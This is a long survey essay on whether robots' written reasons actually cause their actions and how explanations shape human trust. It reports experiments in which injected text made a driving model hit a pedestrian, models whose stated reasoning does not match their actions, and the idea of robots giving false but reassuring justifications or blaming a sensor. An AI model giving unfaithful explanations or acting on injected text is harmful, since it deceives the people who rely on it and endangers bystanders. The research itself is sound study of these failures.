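Some vision-language-action models write brief reasoning before they act. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo, for example, might write that it should stop for a stop sign, and a second network then generates the car's path for the next few seconds.

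Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a way to reward a model during training for doing what it has written. A program converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the manoeuvre described in the text. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. Post-training that included this reward improved consistency between the text and the planned path by 37%.

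Foutter and colleagues check more of the chain with a program called Pinocchio. For instance, it also checks whether the description fits the scene and whether the stated justification follows from the description. They used it to train a driving model, then tested the model on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The model was consistent at every step in 61.4% of them, compared with 43.4% for one they had trained only to plan accurate paths, but it was about 5% less accurate.

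But consistency doesn't show that the text caused the action. A speech module that picked a sentence to fit the finished route would score perfectly on Nvidia's measure, and Foutter and colleagues call their own checks necessary but not sufficient. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the network that draws the path in Alpamayo has access to everything the language model has processed, including the camera images and the car's recent motion. The car could therefore brake because of what is in the images, regardless of the text.

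#### Editing the text

Researchers can test whether the norms a robot states match what caused its decision by replacing its text and leaving the images unchanged. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber with three models in a driving simulator. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure, and the planned path didn't change at all.

The ORION model initially looked the most consistent. At low speeds, its planned action matched its text 96.5% of the time when the text called for acceleration and 85.7% of the time when it called for slowing down. But when the researchers gave ORION texts they had written themselves, only the text calling for acceleration made it brake more than usual.

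They also took a text that ORION had written during a drive in which it braked, and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9% of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words barely changed the effect, and replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated nearly doubled it, to 0.85 metres. The text was therefore affecting the car, but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and actions usually agree because both respond to the same images.

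The same problem affects another measure of faithfulness. *Fast ECoT* (2025) interrupts a robot arm's reasoning after each step, makes it act immediately, and measures how much the action differs from the one it would have taken after finishing. A large difference is supposed to show that the action depends on the rest of the reasoning. A model like ORION could score well on this measure even though it reacts to words regardless of their meaning.

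Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a stopped car when the road was empty, it covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. An inserted instruction to accelerate slightly lengthened its planned path. The effects were three to five times weaker in the earlier Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because the version they downloaded lacked the reinforcement learning that strengthens the link between text and action. Both models had trained on real roads, which looked different from the simulator's images. This difference probably made them rely more on the text, so the effects may be smaller on a real road.

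Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, the car hit them in three of four trials. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

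"I accelerated because the road was clear" would have been a faithful answer after one of those crashes, even though the road wasn't clear. Someone investigating a complaint therefore needs to check both whether the stated reason was true and whether it caused the decision.

Correcting the model's written reasoning can also make the car safer. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left. The light for traffic going straight was green, but the left-turn arrow was yellow. The model wrote that it should accelerate because of the green light. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, it planned to stop. They then trained a second model to detect faulty reasoning and steer it while Alpamayo was still writing. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

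#### One robot arm, two results

Karnik and colleagues got very different results with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes new reasoning before each burst of ten movements. About 81% of these texts included an intention to grasp or release something. After those texts, the fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%. The 76.1% may overstate the mismatch, since a robot could reasonably write "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still on the way there. Opposite movements, such as closing the fingers when the stated intention was to release, are harder to explain.

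In 100 trials, DeepThinkVLA completed its task 86% of the time with the text it generated, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Its gripper commands changed when the text changed, but not in the direction the new text described.

Trinh and colleagues found a case where the same model's text mattered a lot. They used ten tasks set in one scene, so the robot can't tell from the images which task to do. A program swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the written reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

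| Object named in the instruction | Object named in the reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 59.3% |

When the robot was given the wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised its success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%, because only the reasoning still named the right object. When the instruction is right, the reasoning mostly repeats information the robot already has. Naming the wrong object in the reasoning still lowered success by about 21 points on these tasks. In an earlier set of runs, it lowered success by only 3 to 6 points on three other groups of tasks, where the scene or the instruction already determined more of what the robot should do.

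Results differ for other robot arms. Trinh and colleagues cite an early test of embodied chain-of-thought, in which a robot writes out its reasoning before moving. Human corrections to the text raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Trinh and colleagues also cite a study of the model GraspVLA. When its reasoning described a different task from its instruction, it did the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction. A robot may write its reasons before moving whether or not they are faithful, so engineers have to test each model in the situations where people will rely on its answers.

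#### Editing the scene

In the hospital test, the engineers changed the robot's load rather than its words. Foutter and colleagues similarly used image-editing software to add hazards to 66 driving scenes, including fires, cyclists falling over and cars coming the wrong way. A model passed if it identified the hazard in its text and changed its path because of it. Alpamayo 1.5 passed in 4.6% of cases. The best model, which Foutter and colleagues had trained with Pinocchio, passed in 7.6%. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

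These scenes were meant to be extreme, and none of the models had trained on artificial images, so the figures probably understate how well the models link reasons to actions in ordinary traffic. The figures still matter because people are most likely to ask for an explanation after something unusual happens.

Asking a model what it would have done may not show an investigator how it would have acted. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones with "what if" questions about recorded street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The models also had to plan a path under the changed conditions. Those that answered better did not plan better paths, and many paths changed too much or stayed the same as in the original scene. The models had only a description of the change to work from, which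 is not how they normally drive, but a robot answering a complaint would have to do the same. Its claim that it would have taken laundry another way is therefore weak evidence unless someone has tested it with laundry.

### Robots with a written constitution

Most of the texts in these experiments contained facts and intentions, such as "the road is clear" or "grasp the bowl". Google DeepMind has also studied robots that receive norms in writing. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines a constitution as a set of rules in ordinary language that designers place at the start of a model's prompt.

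The model receives the rules, which don't change its training, along with a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction. It has to decide whether the instruction breaks a rule. The researchers also ask it for a reason, a safer alternative and the number of the relevant rule. In one example, somebody tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answers that this would violate its constitution and cites rule 2, which covers hazards such as fire.

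Sermanet and colleagues scored constitutions by how often the model's verdicts agreed with people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable. These scores don't measure what a robot went on to do. They also propose a separate "safety brain" that would stop forbidden instructions from reaching the robot's body, but they built only the part that checks instructions.

To find out how much the rules contributed, the researchers repeated the test after telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey any constitution it had.

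| Constitution | Agreement with people, normal model | Agreement with people, values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated constitution, 128 rules | 87.7% | 80.9% |

For the normal model, even the best constitution added only about 4 percentage points. The model had probably already learned that nobody should leave a lit stove unattended, so it might have objected without rule 2. With its values reversed, the model depended much more on the rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the model without a constitution whether an instruction was undesirable, not whether it broke a rule, and reversed values affect the answer to the first question more directly. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the rules can control the verdict.

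The model may not have applied the rule it cited. In the stove example, it gives the rule number after its verdict and reason, so it may have looked for a suitable rule after deciding. To check, the researchers could delete rule 2 and ask again. If the model still objected but cited another safety rule, the result would be ambiguous, because either the model never needed a rule or the constitution contains two that forbid the same thing. This problem will be common in long constitutions. The best one is about 298,000 characters long, and Sermanet and colleagues found that rules tend to become more alike as software revises them.

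Reversing a rule is more informative than deleting it. If a hospital robot plans its routes with a language model and has a rule that urgent medicine comes before quiet hours, the hospital could tell it that quiet hours come first. If the robot then started taking urgent medicine around the ward, the rule must have been guiding it. If it kept going past the ward and cited some other rule to justify this, the hospital would know not to trust the rules it cites.

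When a robot cites a rule that makes little sense in the situation, the citation can be better evidence that the rule caused its decision than a sensible citation would be. In a live demonstration, the model generated an objection to cutting a banana with a knife because it classified the banana as a fragile item, which one of its rules protected. Common sense alone is unlikely to have produced that objection, so the rule probably did.

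### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity to try to find out what it is computing. They already know something about how information flows through a robot's model. For example, Alpamayo's design allows images to influence its driving path without passing through the text. But researchers can't tell from the design how much this happens on a particular trip.

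Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from the network's activity. A probe might reliably detect whether the hospital robot is carrying medicine. This would show that the information is somewhere in the network, but not that it affects the route. A probe might easily detect medicine in the robot from the 96-and-95 test if a camera could see its load.

Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence of what causes a robot's decisions than only reading that activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Bear Häon and colleagues found patterns inside two robot models that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening these patterns changed how the robot moved without retraining the model. So researchers can identify some of the causes of a robot's movements.

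A priority such as "urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" is much more complex than a concept such as "fast". It determines what the robot does across many situations, and a learned network may not store it in any one place. Even if a researcher found patterns for "urgent" and "quiet", they would still have to show that the first overrides the second when the two conflict. For now, the hospital would learn more from swapping the load and seeing whether the robot acts differently.

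### What is left of the three views

The first view needs the most revision. R5's display was convincing because its messages came from the software that chose the action. ORION's text also comes from the system that drives the car, but the text's meaning doesn't explain the driving. A hospital would mislead patients if it showed them such text as an account of how its robot works. It could instead give a limited but accurate account of the process by reporting test results, for example that the robot takes the same route with medicine and laundry on at least 91 nights in 100.

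Supporters of the second view can fairly say that people invent reasons too. This excuses a robot less than a porter, because engineers can rerun the robot's night with a different load and see whether its decision changes. But the second view doesn't require the cited norm to have caused the decision. Whatever its network computed, the robot can truthfully say, "The hospital allows urgent medicine past this ward at night," as long as the hospital has that rule and the medicine is urgent. Patients might take this to mean that the robot came this way *because* the medicine was urgent, which it can't truthfully say, so its designers should word the statement to prevent that misunderstanding.

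The third view can still serve as a test that some learned robots could pass. Suppose that after more training the robot still takes medicine past the ward but takes laundry that way on only 4 nights in 100. It could then say that it came this way because the medicine was urgent, and this would nearly always be true. But it could say that it was following the hospital's rule only if its route changed when the hospital changed the rule, as happens with robots whose rules are explicit. A robot with a constitution might meet this stricter condition, but somebody would have to test it with different rules to find out.

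Designers can also make a robot's stated reasons affect what it does by checking each action against them before the robot moves. The 2025 paper *Do What You Say* defines a "faithfulness gap" between a robot's written plan and what its movements bring about. According to Karnik and colleagues, the paper's method chooses an action that fits the plan from several possible ones. A governor that enforced the hospital's rules would work in much the same way.

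Nguyen and colleagues warn that linking a robot's actions more tightly to its text also lets mistakes in the text affect how it moves. The hospital would therefore need to check what the robot wrote about its load before letting it act.

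## What each kind of answer does to trust and blame

A hospital that has run these tests knows which answers its robot can truthfully give, but not how patients will react to them. The answer "I could have gone round your ward, but that would have taken four minutes" was true of the original planner. The answer about urgent medicine was false, but most patients would probably forgive the robot sooner if it gave that one.

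Blame concerns what the robot did, while trust concerns what people expect it to do. Voiklis and Malle's *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* treats blame as depending partly on what people think someone believed, wanted and intended. An answer to "why?" supplies that information, whether or not it is true, so it can change how much people blame a robot even if nothing else about the robot changes. The same answer may not change their trust, and a patient who forgives the robot for what it did tonight might still ask for a bed further from the corridor.

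### Justifications against bare explanations

The strongest evidence for answering with norms comes from Malle and Phillips (2023), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. They studied robots facing conflicting norms, where any action breaks one norm and somebody will disapprove. In three experiments with 3,596 people in total, they compared explanations alone with justifications, which also included the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications did more to reduce disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

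For the hospital robot, the explanation might be "I came this way because it was quickest." The justification might be "Someone upstairs needs this medicine urgently, and that comes before quiet hours."

Malle and Phillips conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act while crediting it with a general competence to make trustworthy decisions. This explains how a patient could think the robot should have gone round the ward and still trust it more after hearing its reason.

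When the justification is false, as it was for the original planner, the robot hasn't earned that credit. The patient's view of this one trip might be reasonable, since the medicine was urgent, but their opinion of the robot's general competence would be wrong.

The experiments also count less against the first view than it might seem. According to *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), the explanations that did worse were causally correct but left out the norms. A causal explanation need not describe a computation. For example, "It was quickest" gives an aim in everyday words, without options, scores or thresholds. Malle and Phillips therefore show that adding a norm helps, but not how people would react to a proper account of how the decision was computed.

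People also seem to miss justifications when a machine leaves them out. In one experiment, people consulted Delphi, a program trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly and found it trustworthy, but faulted it for not justifying its verdicts. They were also hesitant to rely on such systems in future.

A norm that excuses a person may not excuse a robot, though. Laakasuo's experiments described a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate a patient by force. People found forced medication less acceptable from a robot nurse than from a human one, and they preferred nurses of either kind to respect the patient's wishes. "The doctor ordered it" would presumably be a weaker defence for the robot. A designer who picks a robot's norms by asking what a good human porter would say could therefore pick the wrong ones.

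### Refusing a harmful order

Hanson and colleagues asked what a robot should say when it has two good reasons to refuse. In their videos, a small humanoid robot called Nao stands between two people, one of them asleep. The other orders it to push a cup onto the sleeper, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The nine orders differ in how wrong they are and in how hard they would be for the robot to carry out.

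Ninety-seven Americans each watched three of these orders. After each order, they chose the refusal they preferred from four, which gave 291 choices. The examples in the table are for the order to throw hot coffee.

| Reason given | What Nao adds to "I cannot do that" | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20 |
| Norm | It would harm Gabby, which would be really wrong | 132 |
| Physical limits | It would have a 100% chance of failing to throw the cup accurately | 13 |
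| Norm and limits | Both of these reasons | 126 |

People wanted the robot to give the norm in 258 of the 291 cases, or 89%. They split almost evenly over whether it should also mention its limits, and this changed little with how wrong or difficult the order was. Some thought mentioning the limits weakened the moral point. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Others thought the extra detail would stop people from asking again. One wanted the robot to share its "full thought process" so that people could oversee it better.

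That last person was asking for something like a process account, but none of the refusals was one. A robot's physical limits are facts about its body, not about how it decided. Suppose Nao's software first checks whether the robot can perform an order, and considers norms only if it can. The process account for an impossible order would then be that it failed the first check. The norm that people liked so much would have played no part in the refusal.

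Hanson and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when a robot refuses an order to throw coffee. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, it implies that it would obey if they were stronger, and if it mentions only the norm, it implies that it is able to throw the coffee. People hear a stated reason as a claim about what the robot would otherwise have done, so even a refusal can mislead them.

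The choices are also weaker evidence about trust than they seem. Hanson and colleagues asked which refusal people preferred, not whether they trusted or blamed the robot. Participants already knew the robot's limits, because they had been told that throwing would be nearly impossible for it. They also thought all the orders were wrong, and even those with an empty cup averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale of wrongness. So they didn't need to hear how the robot had weighed the sleeper's interests against anything else, whereas the woken patient might.

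### Admitting to a choice

A robot that has made a trade-off can say so in plain words. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) used a computer game with 44 students, most of them Dutch, to test how such an explanation affects trust.

The students were told to scout an area for enemy troops thoroughly and quickly. A partner who could detect explosives led the way. The partner was a four-legged robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. An experimenter in another room controlled both. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It did no harm, but it showed that the partner's route had been dangerous.

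The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error version, it said it had failed to advise the student correctly and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the choice version, it said, "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving." Both versions acknowledged that the student had been in danger. Each student played two missions and heard one explanation in each.

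The students rated three parts of trustworthiness on five-point scales. *Ability* is competence at the task, *benevolence* is concern for the student's interests, and *integrity* is honesty and adherence to acceptable principles. The averages below combine both kinds of partner because the students gave the robot and the soldier similar ratings.

| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
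|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error almost completely restored ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity. Admitting a choice partly restored the ability rating, left integrity about the same and lowered benevolence further. The final benevolence ratings differed by 1.1 points, slightly more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). The students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice, though they were not clearly less willing to take it on another mission.

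Besides describing an error rather than a choice, the error explanation was the only one that admitted failure, and Kox and colleagues think this may have worked as an apology. The study also had no group whose partner stayed silent, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion.

The choice version is hard to assign to either of the first two views. It reveals a trade-off, as a process account of the hospital robot would, but it is also partly a justification, because it appeals to speed, which the students' instructions had told them to value. A poor justification may be worse than none, especially for the person who bore the risk.

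*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a better reason for putting someone second can work well. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to come and help with a fire. It told half the players only "I'm busy." It told the others that it couldn't come yet and added, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both versions the robot really was helping somebody else, though the players couldn't see this, and it came back after 30 seconds.

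Trust fell in both groups from about 8 to between 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, so hearing the reason did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end of the game, trust had risen to 7.9 among players who had heard the reason and 6.2 among the others (p = 0.026). The result was less impressive on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where scores fell by 5.8 points with the reason and 6.4 without it.

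Each robot put something ahead of the person it was working with, a stranger's life in one game and time in the other. The games differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that people care more about what a robot put first than about whether it made a choice. This is a problem for the hospital because the original planner's true reason, saving four minutes, resembles the one that lowered benevolence. Helping somebody upstairs resembles the reason that let trust recover, but it was false.

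The error result is even more tempting to designers. If the hospital cared only about ratings, its robot might do best to tell the patient that a faulty sensor had failed to recognise the ward.

### Do people distrust a machine that calculates?

The students' reaction might reflect a wider dislike of machines that weigh people's interests. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, partly because machines seem to lack a mind that can think and feel. A robot that told a patient "5 against 8" would give the patient a reason for that worry.

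But people also expect robots to calculate. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people to judge a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human. Kox and colleagues summarise this research as showing that, in a trolley dilemma, people blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it.

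How a machine presents a trade-off also matters. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with chatbots that sounded either warm or competent. When the stakes were high, participants credited the competent one with more moral agency, particularly if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more people. Zhang, one of the researchers, thinks people want careful reasoning and a sense of accountability in such cases. However, moral agency isn't the same as trustworthiness, and the chatbots only gave advice.

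When a robot has a practical problem and no moral conflict, explaining more of its reasoning can increase trust. *REX* (2024) compared a robot that did nothing about a problem with versions that fixed it and explained themselves. People trusted the robot more, and were more satisfied with it, when it explained the reasoning behind the problem and the repair than when it named only the type of problem. In about a quarter of the comments on the explanations, people said the explanations gave useful background to what the robot had done.

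None of these experiments showed people the robot's calculation. Approving of a robot that saves the larger group is different from learning that it assigns 5 points to an undisturbed ward. Patients might resent any number attached to their sleep, or only one that seems too low. The hospital could address the first objection by describing the trade-off in words instead, but that would only delay the second.

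### Reasons that don't suit a robot

Norm-based answers also reuse things people say to each other, some of which sound absurd coming from a machine. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) showed 292 Americans a picture of a person or a Nao robot offering them a cookie. The person or robot claimed to have some left over after having food with friends. In half the cases, the offer included two dollars for anyone who ate one.

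Such generosity makes people suspicious. They imagine *phantom costs*, which are hidden risks or bad intentions that would explain the offer. Lebrun and colleagues tested whether an implausible reason adds to the suspicion. On a seven-point plausibility scale, people rated the story about friends 5.45 when a person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. Those who found it less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the speaker less and were less likely to take the cookie.

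Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it. No robot in the study offered a reason that suited a robot, such as having been sent by a café. People who already distrusted Nao may also have been more likely to dismiss its story. The result therefore supports caution about human-sounding answers but does not prove that they cause distrust.

It also doesn't count against norms in general. A robot needs no friends, appetite or feelings to follow the norm "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours", and a hospital could easily have built one that followed it. "I couldn't bear to keep her waiting", by contrast, implies feelings. But people can detect only the falsehoods that clash with what they know about robots. They know that Nao doesn't eat, but not what inputs a hospital planner has, so they wouldn't notice that the sentence about medicine is false.

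### Páez on two kinds of trust

Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, argues that this is a general problem. Designers try to win trust either by making a robot easy to read as a mind, so that people naturally explain its behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, or by making it transparent, so that people can find out how it reaches its decisions. Reading a robot as a mind may produce *subjective trust*, which grows out of rapport and a sense of understanding. Transparency supports *objective trust*, which rests on grounds for thinking the robot's decisions are warranted.

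According to Páez, these goals conflict because the features that serve one can defeat the other. For example, a technique called AI rationalisation generates the explanation a human might have given for the same behaviour. Its inventors do not claim that the explanation matches the real decision process. They offer it because it is quick and satisfies non-experts. Páez writes that "in a sense, we have created lying robots," noting that the explanations are strictly false and come without any warning.

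Páez also expects a conflict in the other direction, with a display of a robot's software making it harder to think of the robot as having a humanlike mind. The R5 experiments give little support for this, since people who watched the video were more likely to say that R5 was thinking if they could see its plan.

One defence of rationalising robots is that people may treat a robot's reasons as they treat each other's. We normally believe what other people tell us unless something suggests that they are dishonest or incompetent, and we couldn't communicate if we demanded proof of everything. Páez finds this defence insufficient where the stakes are high, as in law, finance and medicine, because people there will want the stated reasons to match the real ones. For other uses, Páez would let designers weigh the benefits of opacity against the risks. A lonely person may never ask how a companion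 robot chooses its words, but the staff responsible for that person's health need to know.

The stakes are hard to judge from a single answer. One disturbed night is a small harm, but a soothing answer about it may also help keep in place a planner that will disturb the ward on many other nights.

Páez accepts that transparency and subjective trust can coexist in principle, as they might if a robot chose its route by ranked norms and then cited those norms.

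### Trust that a robot hasn't earned

An answer can restore trust without giving people any reason for it. In the military game, the students' ratings of the partner's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after it told them its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. Nobody had repaired the sensor, and the students still had to follow it. Kox and colleagues report that some students blamed only the sensor, not the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

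The lower benevolence ratings after the choice explanation were easier to defend, because the students had learned that their partner would put speed before their safety. Kox and colleagues say that such losses can be a sensible response, since the aim is calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. The answer that did worst in the ratings may therefore have been the more useful one.

People can also respond well to an outright denial. Sebo (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, describes an earlier experiment about a tax accountant accused of deliberately filing taxes improperly. Participants trusted the accountant more after a denial that blamed office politics than after an apology. Denial may work less well for robots. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now*, found that a robot's denial caused people more discomfort than an apology or compensation did.

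Compensation has the advantage of changing more than the wording. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared it with apology, denial, explanation and silence after both moral and performance failures, and found that compensation repaired trust best. The robot can't restore the patient's lost sleep, but the hospital could send it round the ward for the rest of the week.

People may turn against a robot when they discover that its answer was false. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) reports how 498 people judged three kinds of robot deception. They generally approved of a robot that lied about something in the outside world, perhaps because it could have had a good reason to. They disapproved of one that pretended to have a capacity or inner state it lacked. They disapproved most of one that concealed a capacity it had, and many held other people, such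 as its designers, partly responsible.

The sentence about urgent medicine probably belongs with pretended capacities, since it suggests that the robot considered urgency. If so, patients who learned the truth might think worse of the robot than if it had said nothing. They might also turn their attention to the hospital, which supporters of the first view would welcome because they never wanted patients to blame the robot. For these supporters, an answer that reduces blame towards the robot is harmless if the blame moves to whoever set the noise penalty, but harmful if nobody receives the complaint.

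### Testing whether trust follows the robot's behaviour

To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to vary how good the robot is, but most of these experiments deliberately kept that constant. Webb and colleagues had the robot behave identically in both versions of the fire game, and the students in the military game encountered the same explosion whichever explanation they were given. In the ShopWorld study, *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, only the wording of the dialogues differed. This is the right way to isolate the effect of words, but it means the results can't show whether people would trust a worse robot less.

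Two experiments did vary the robot's performance. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a robot that made ten sets of four grasps, with a randomly chosen grasping algorithm for each set. People could move a slider whenever their trust changed. They could also see which algorithm the robot was using, so that they could blame a failure on that algorithm and not on the robot as a whole. In *Oops, I Did It Again*, by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), 54 people worked on a physical task with a robot that failed in different ways and showed no, partial or full awareness of its failures. Both current and earlier failures affected trust, and people rated the robot higher when it showed any awareness. Neither experiment compared answers that give norms with answers that describe the robot's decision process, or tested how people react to true and false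 reasons.

The missing comparison matters because a patient should trust a robot's answer more if robots that don't follow the rule rarely give the same answer. Suppose half of all hospital robots follow the rule about urgent medicine. If every robot recites the rule after waking someone, the chance that the patient's robot follows it is still 50%. If all the robots that follow the rule recite it, but only one in ten of the others do, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

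This is especially hard to study with scenarios and videos. People who judge a described robot haven't lost sleep because of it, and they usually have to take the description as true. They hear one answer and never see the robot again, so they can't notice that it gives the same excuse every night or that it also brings laundry past the ward. Opinions can change over time even in a short game. In the fire game, the reason made no clear difference until later, and in the military game, the students trusted their partner less on the second mission than on the first.

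A better experiment would have people share a building with one of two robots for several weeks. One robot would follow the rule about urgent medicine, and the other would take the same route with any load. Each would explain itself with the rule, the trade-off in words, or the scores. The researchers would compare how much people trusted the two robots after each kind of answer. If the rule raised trust in both robots equally, it would have reassured people without helping them tell a good robot from a bad one. If the scores lowered trust only in the robot that ignored its load, they would have helped people tell the difference, as supporters of the first view hope, even if everybody disliked hearing them.

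## Which answer helps people predict the robot and coordinate with it

A nurse pushing a bed meets the hospital robot at a narrow door. She needs to know which of them will wait, because they will collide if both go ahead and neither will get through if both hold back. An answer the robot gave her last week can help her now only if it told her something about how the robot generally behaves.

### Predicting a stranger

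People predict and coordinate with strangers all day. According to Robohub, they can do this because they readily guess what others believe and want, and because they know which norms others are likely to follow. If everyone in a hospital knows that beds go first, a visitor and a porter pushing a bed who reach a lift together don't have to work out each other's plans.

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, gives driving on the right as an example of a useful norm. If people could drive anywhere on the road, as they could before the early twentieth century, everyone would have to go slowly and there would still be jams and accidents. Keeping to one side makes the roads safer and faster for everyone. Kuipers thinks norms exist to make this kind of cooperation possible. Cooperation makes a society richer but leaves each person open to exploitation, and norms discourage exploitation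 enough for people to take the risk.

The rule about which side of the road to drive on works however each driver makes decisions. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) formalize this idea by defining an institution as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms, such as "a goalkeeper must defend its goal". The same football institution can apply to children in a meadow, with two trees as goalposts, or to a team of robots. The norms don't specify how a player chooses a move. They also argue that shared norms reduce the need for robots to communicate, and cite work by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who used traffic rules to keep small robots moving without constant negotiation or a central controller.

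The need to predict the robot is a good argument for norm-based answers. "I keep to the right and let beds go first" is short, and a visitor can apply it in a corridor they have never seen. The planner's numbers, such as "5 against 8", describe only one trip. Even a nurse who had memorised the planner's whole formula would need to know the length of every detour to predict the next trip.

A robot can also be predictable in this way without using the norm. If a learned robot consistently keeps to the right, the visitor can rely on that whatever the network computed. For everyday coordination, then, a norm-based answer has to describe the robot's behavior accurately, but it need not be faithful to how the robot computes its decisions. An unfaithful answer can mislead people when conditions change, however. Suppose the robot keeps to the right only because every corridor in its training had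 a handrail on the left. In a new wing with handrails on both sides, it may drift into the middle, and people who had heard only the norm would not expect that.

### Crossing in front of a car

Even a norm that really guides the machine can leave out what a person needs to know. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a self-driving car. Crossing is worth 2 points if the car yields and costs 100 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. If the car yields with probability *p*, the average result of crossing is

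2*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 102*p* − 100.

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 100/102, or about 98%.

| How often the car yields | Average result of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | −1.06 | Wait |
| 98% | −0.04 | Wait |
| 99% | 0.98 | Cross |

Suppose the car's software contains the rule "yield to anyone at a crossing" and applies it to every person it detects. It detects 99 people in 100 in dry weather and 97 in heavy rain. If the car tells pedestrians "I yield at crossings", that is all they need to know on a dry day, but in heavy rain the same sentence will lead them to cross when they should wait. The rule is just as faithful in the rain, because it still determines what the car does about everyone it detects, but pedestrians also need to know that the sensors miss more people.

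The robot could fill this gap by telling the pedestrian, "I sometimes miss people in heavy rain." The pedestrian doesn't need a full account of how the robot computes its decisions, and the detection network's scores and thresholds would be useless to someone standing at a kerb.

A lamp that lights up when the car has detected somebody would be better still. If the lamp is never wrong, a pedestrian can cross when it is lit and wait when it isn't. In the rain they would gain 2 points in 97 cases out of 100 and lose nothing in the other three, for an average of 1.94. That beats always waiting, and even beats crossing without a lamp on a dry day. But the lamp has to depend on the same software as the brakes. If the car fails to stop more than about 2% of the time when the lamp is lit, the pedestrian is better off ignoring it.

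The numbers also make the problem look easier than it is, because few people would consider being hit by a car only fifty times as bad as getting across is good. With a loss of 10,000 points, the car would have to yield more than 99.98% of the time. No pedestrian could learn from experience whether a car yields that often.

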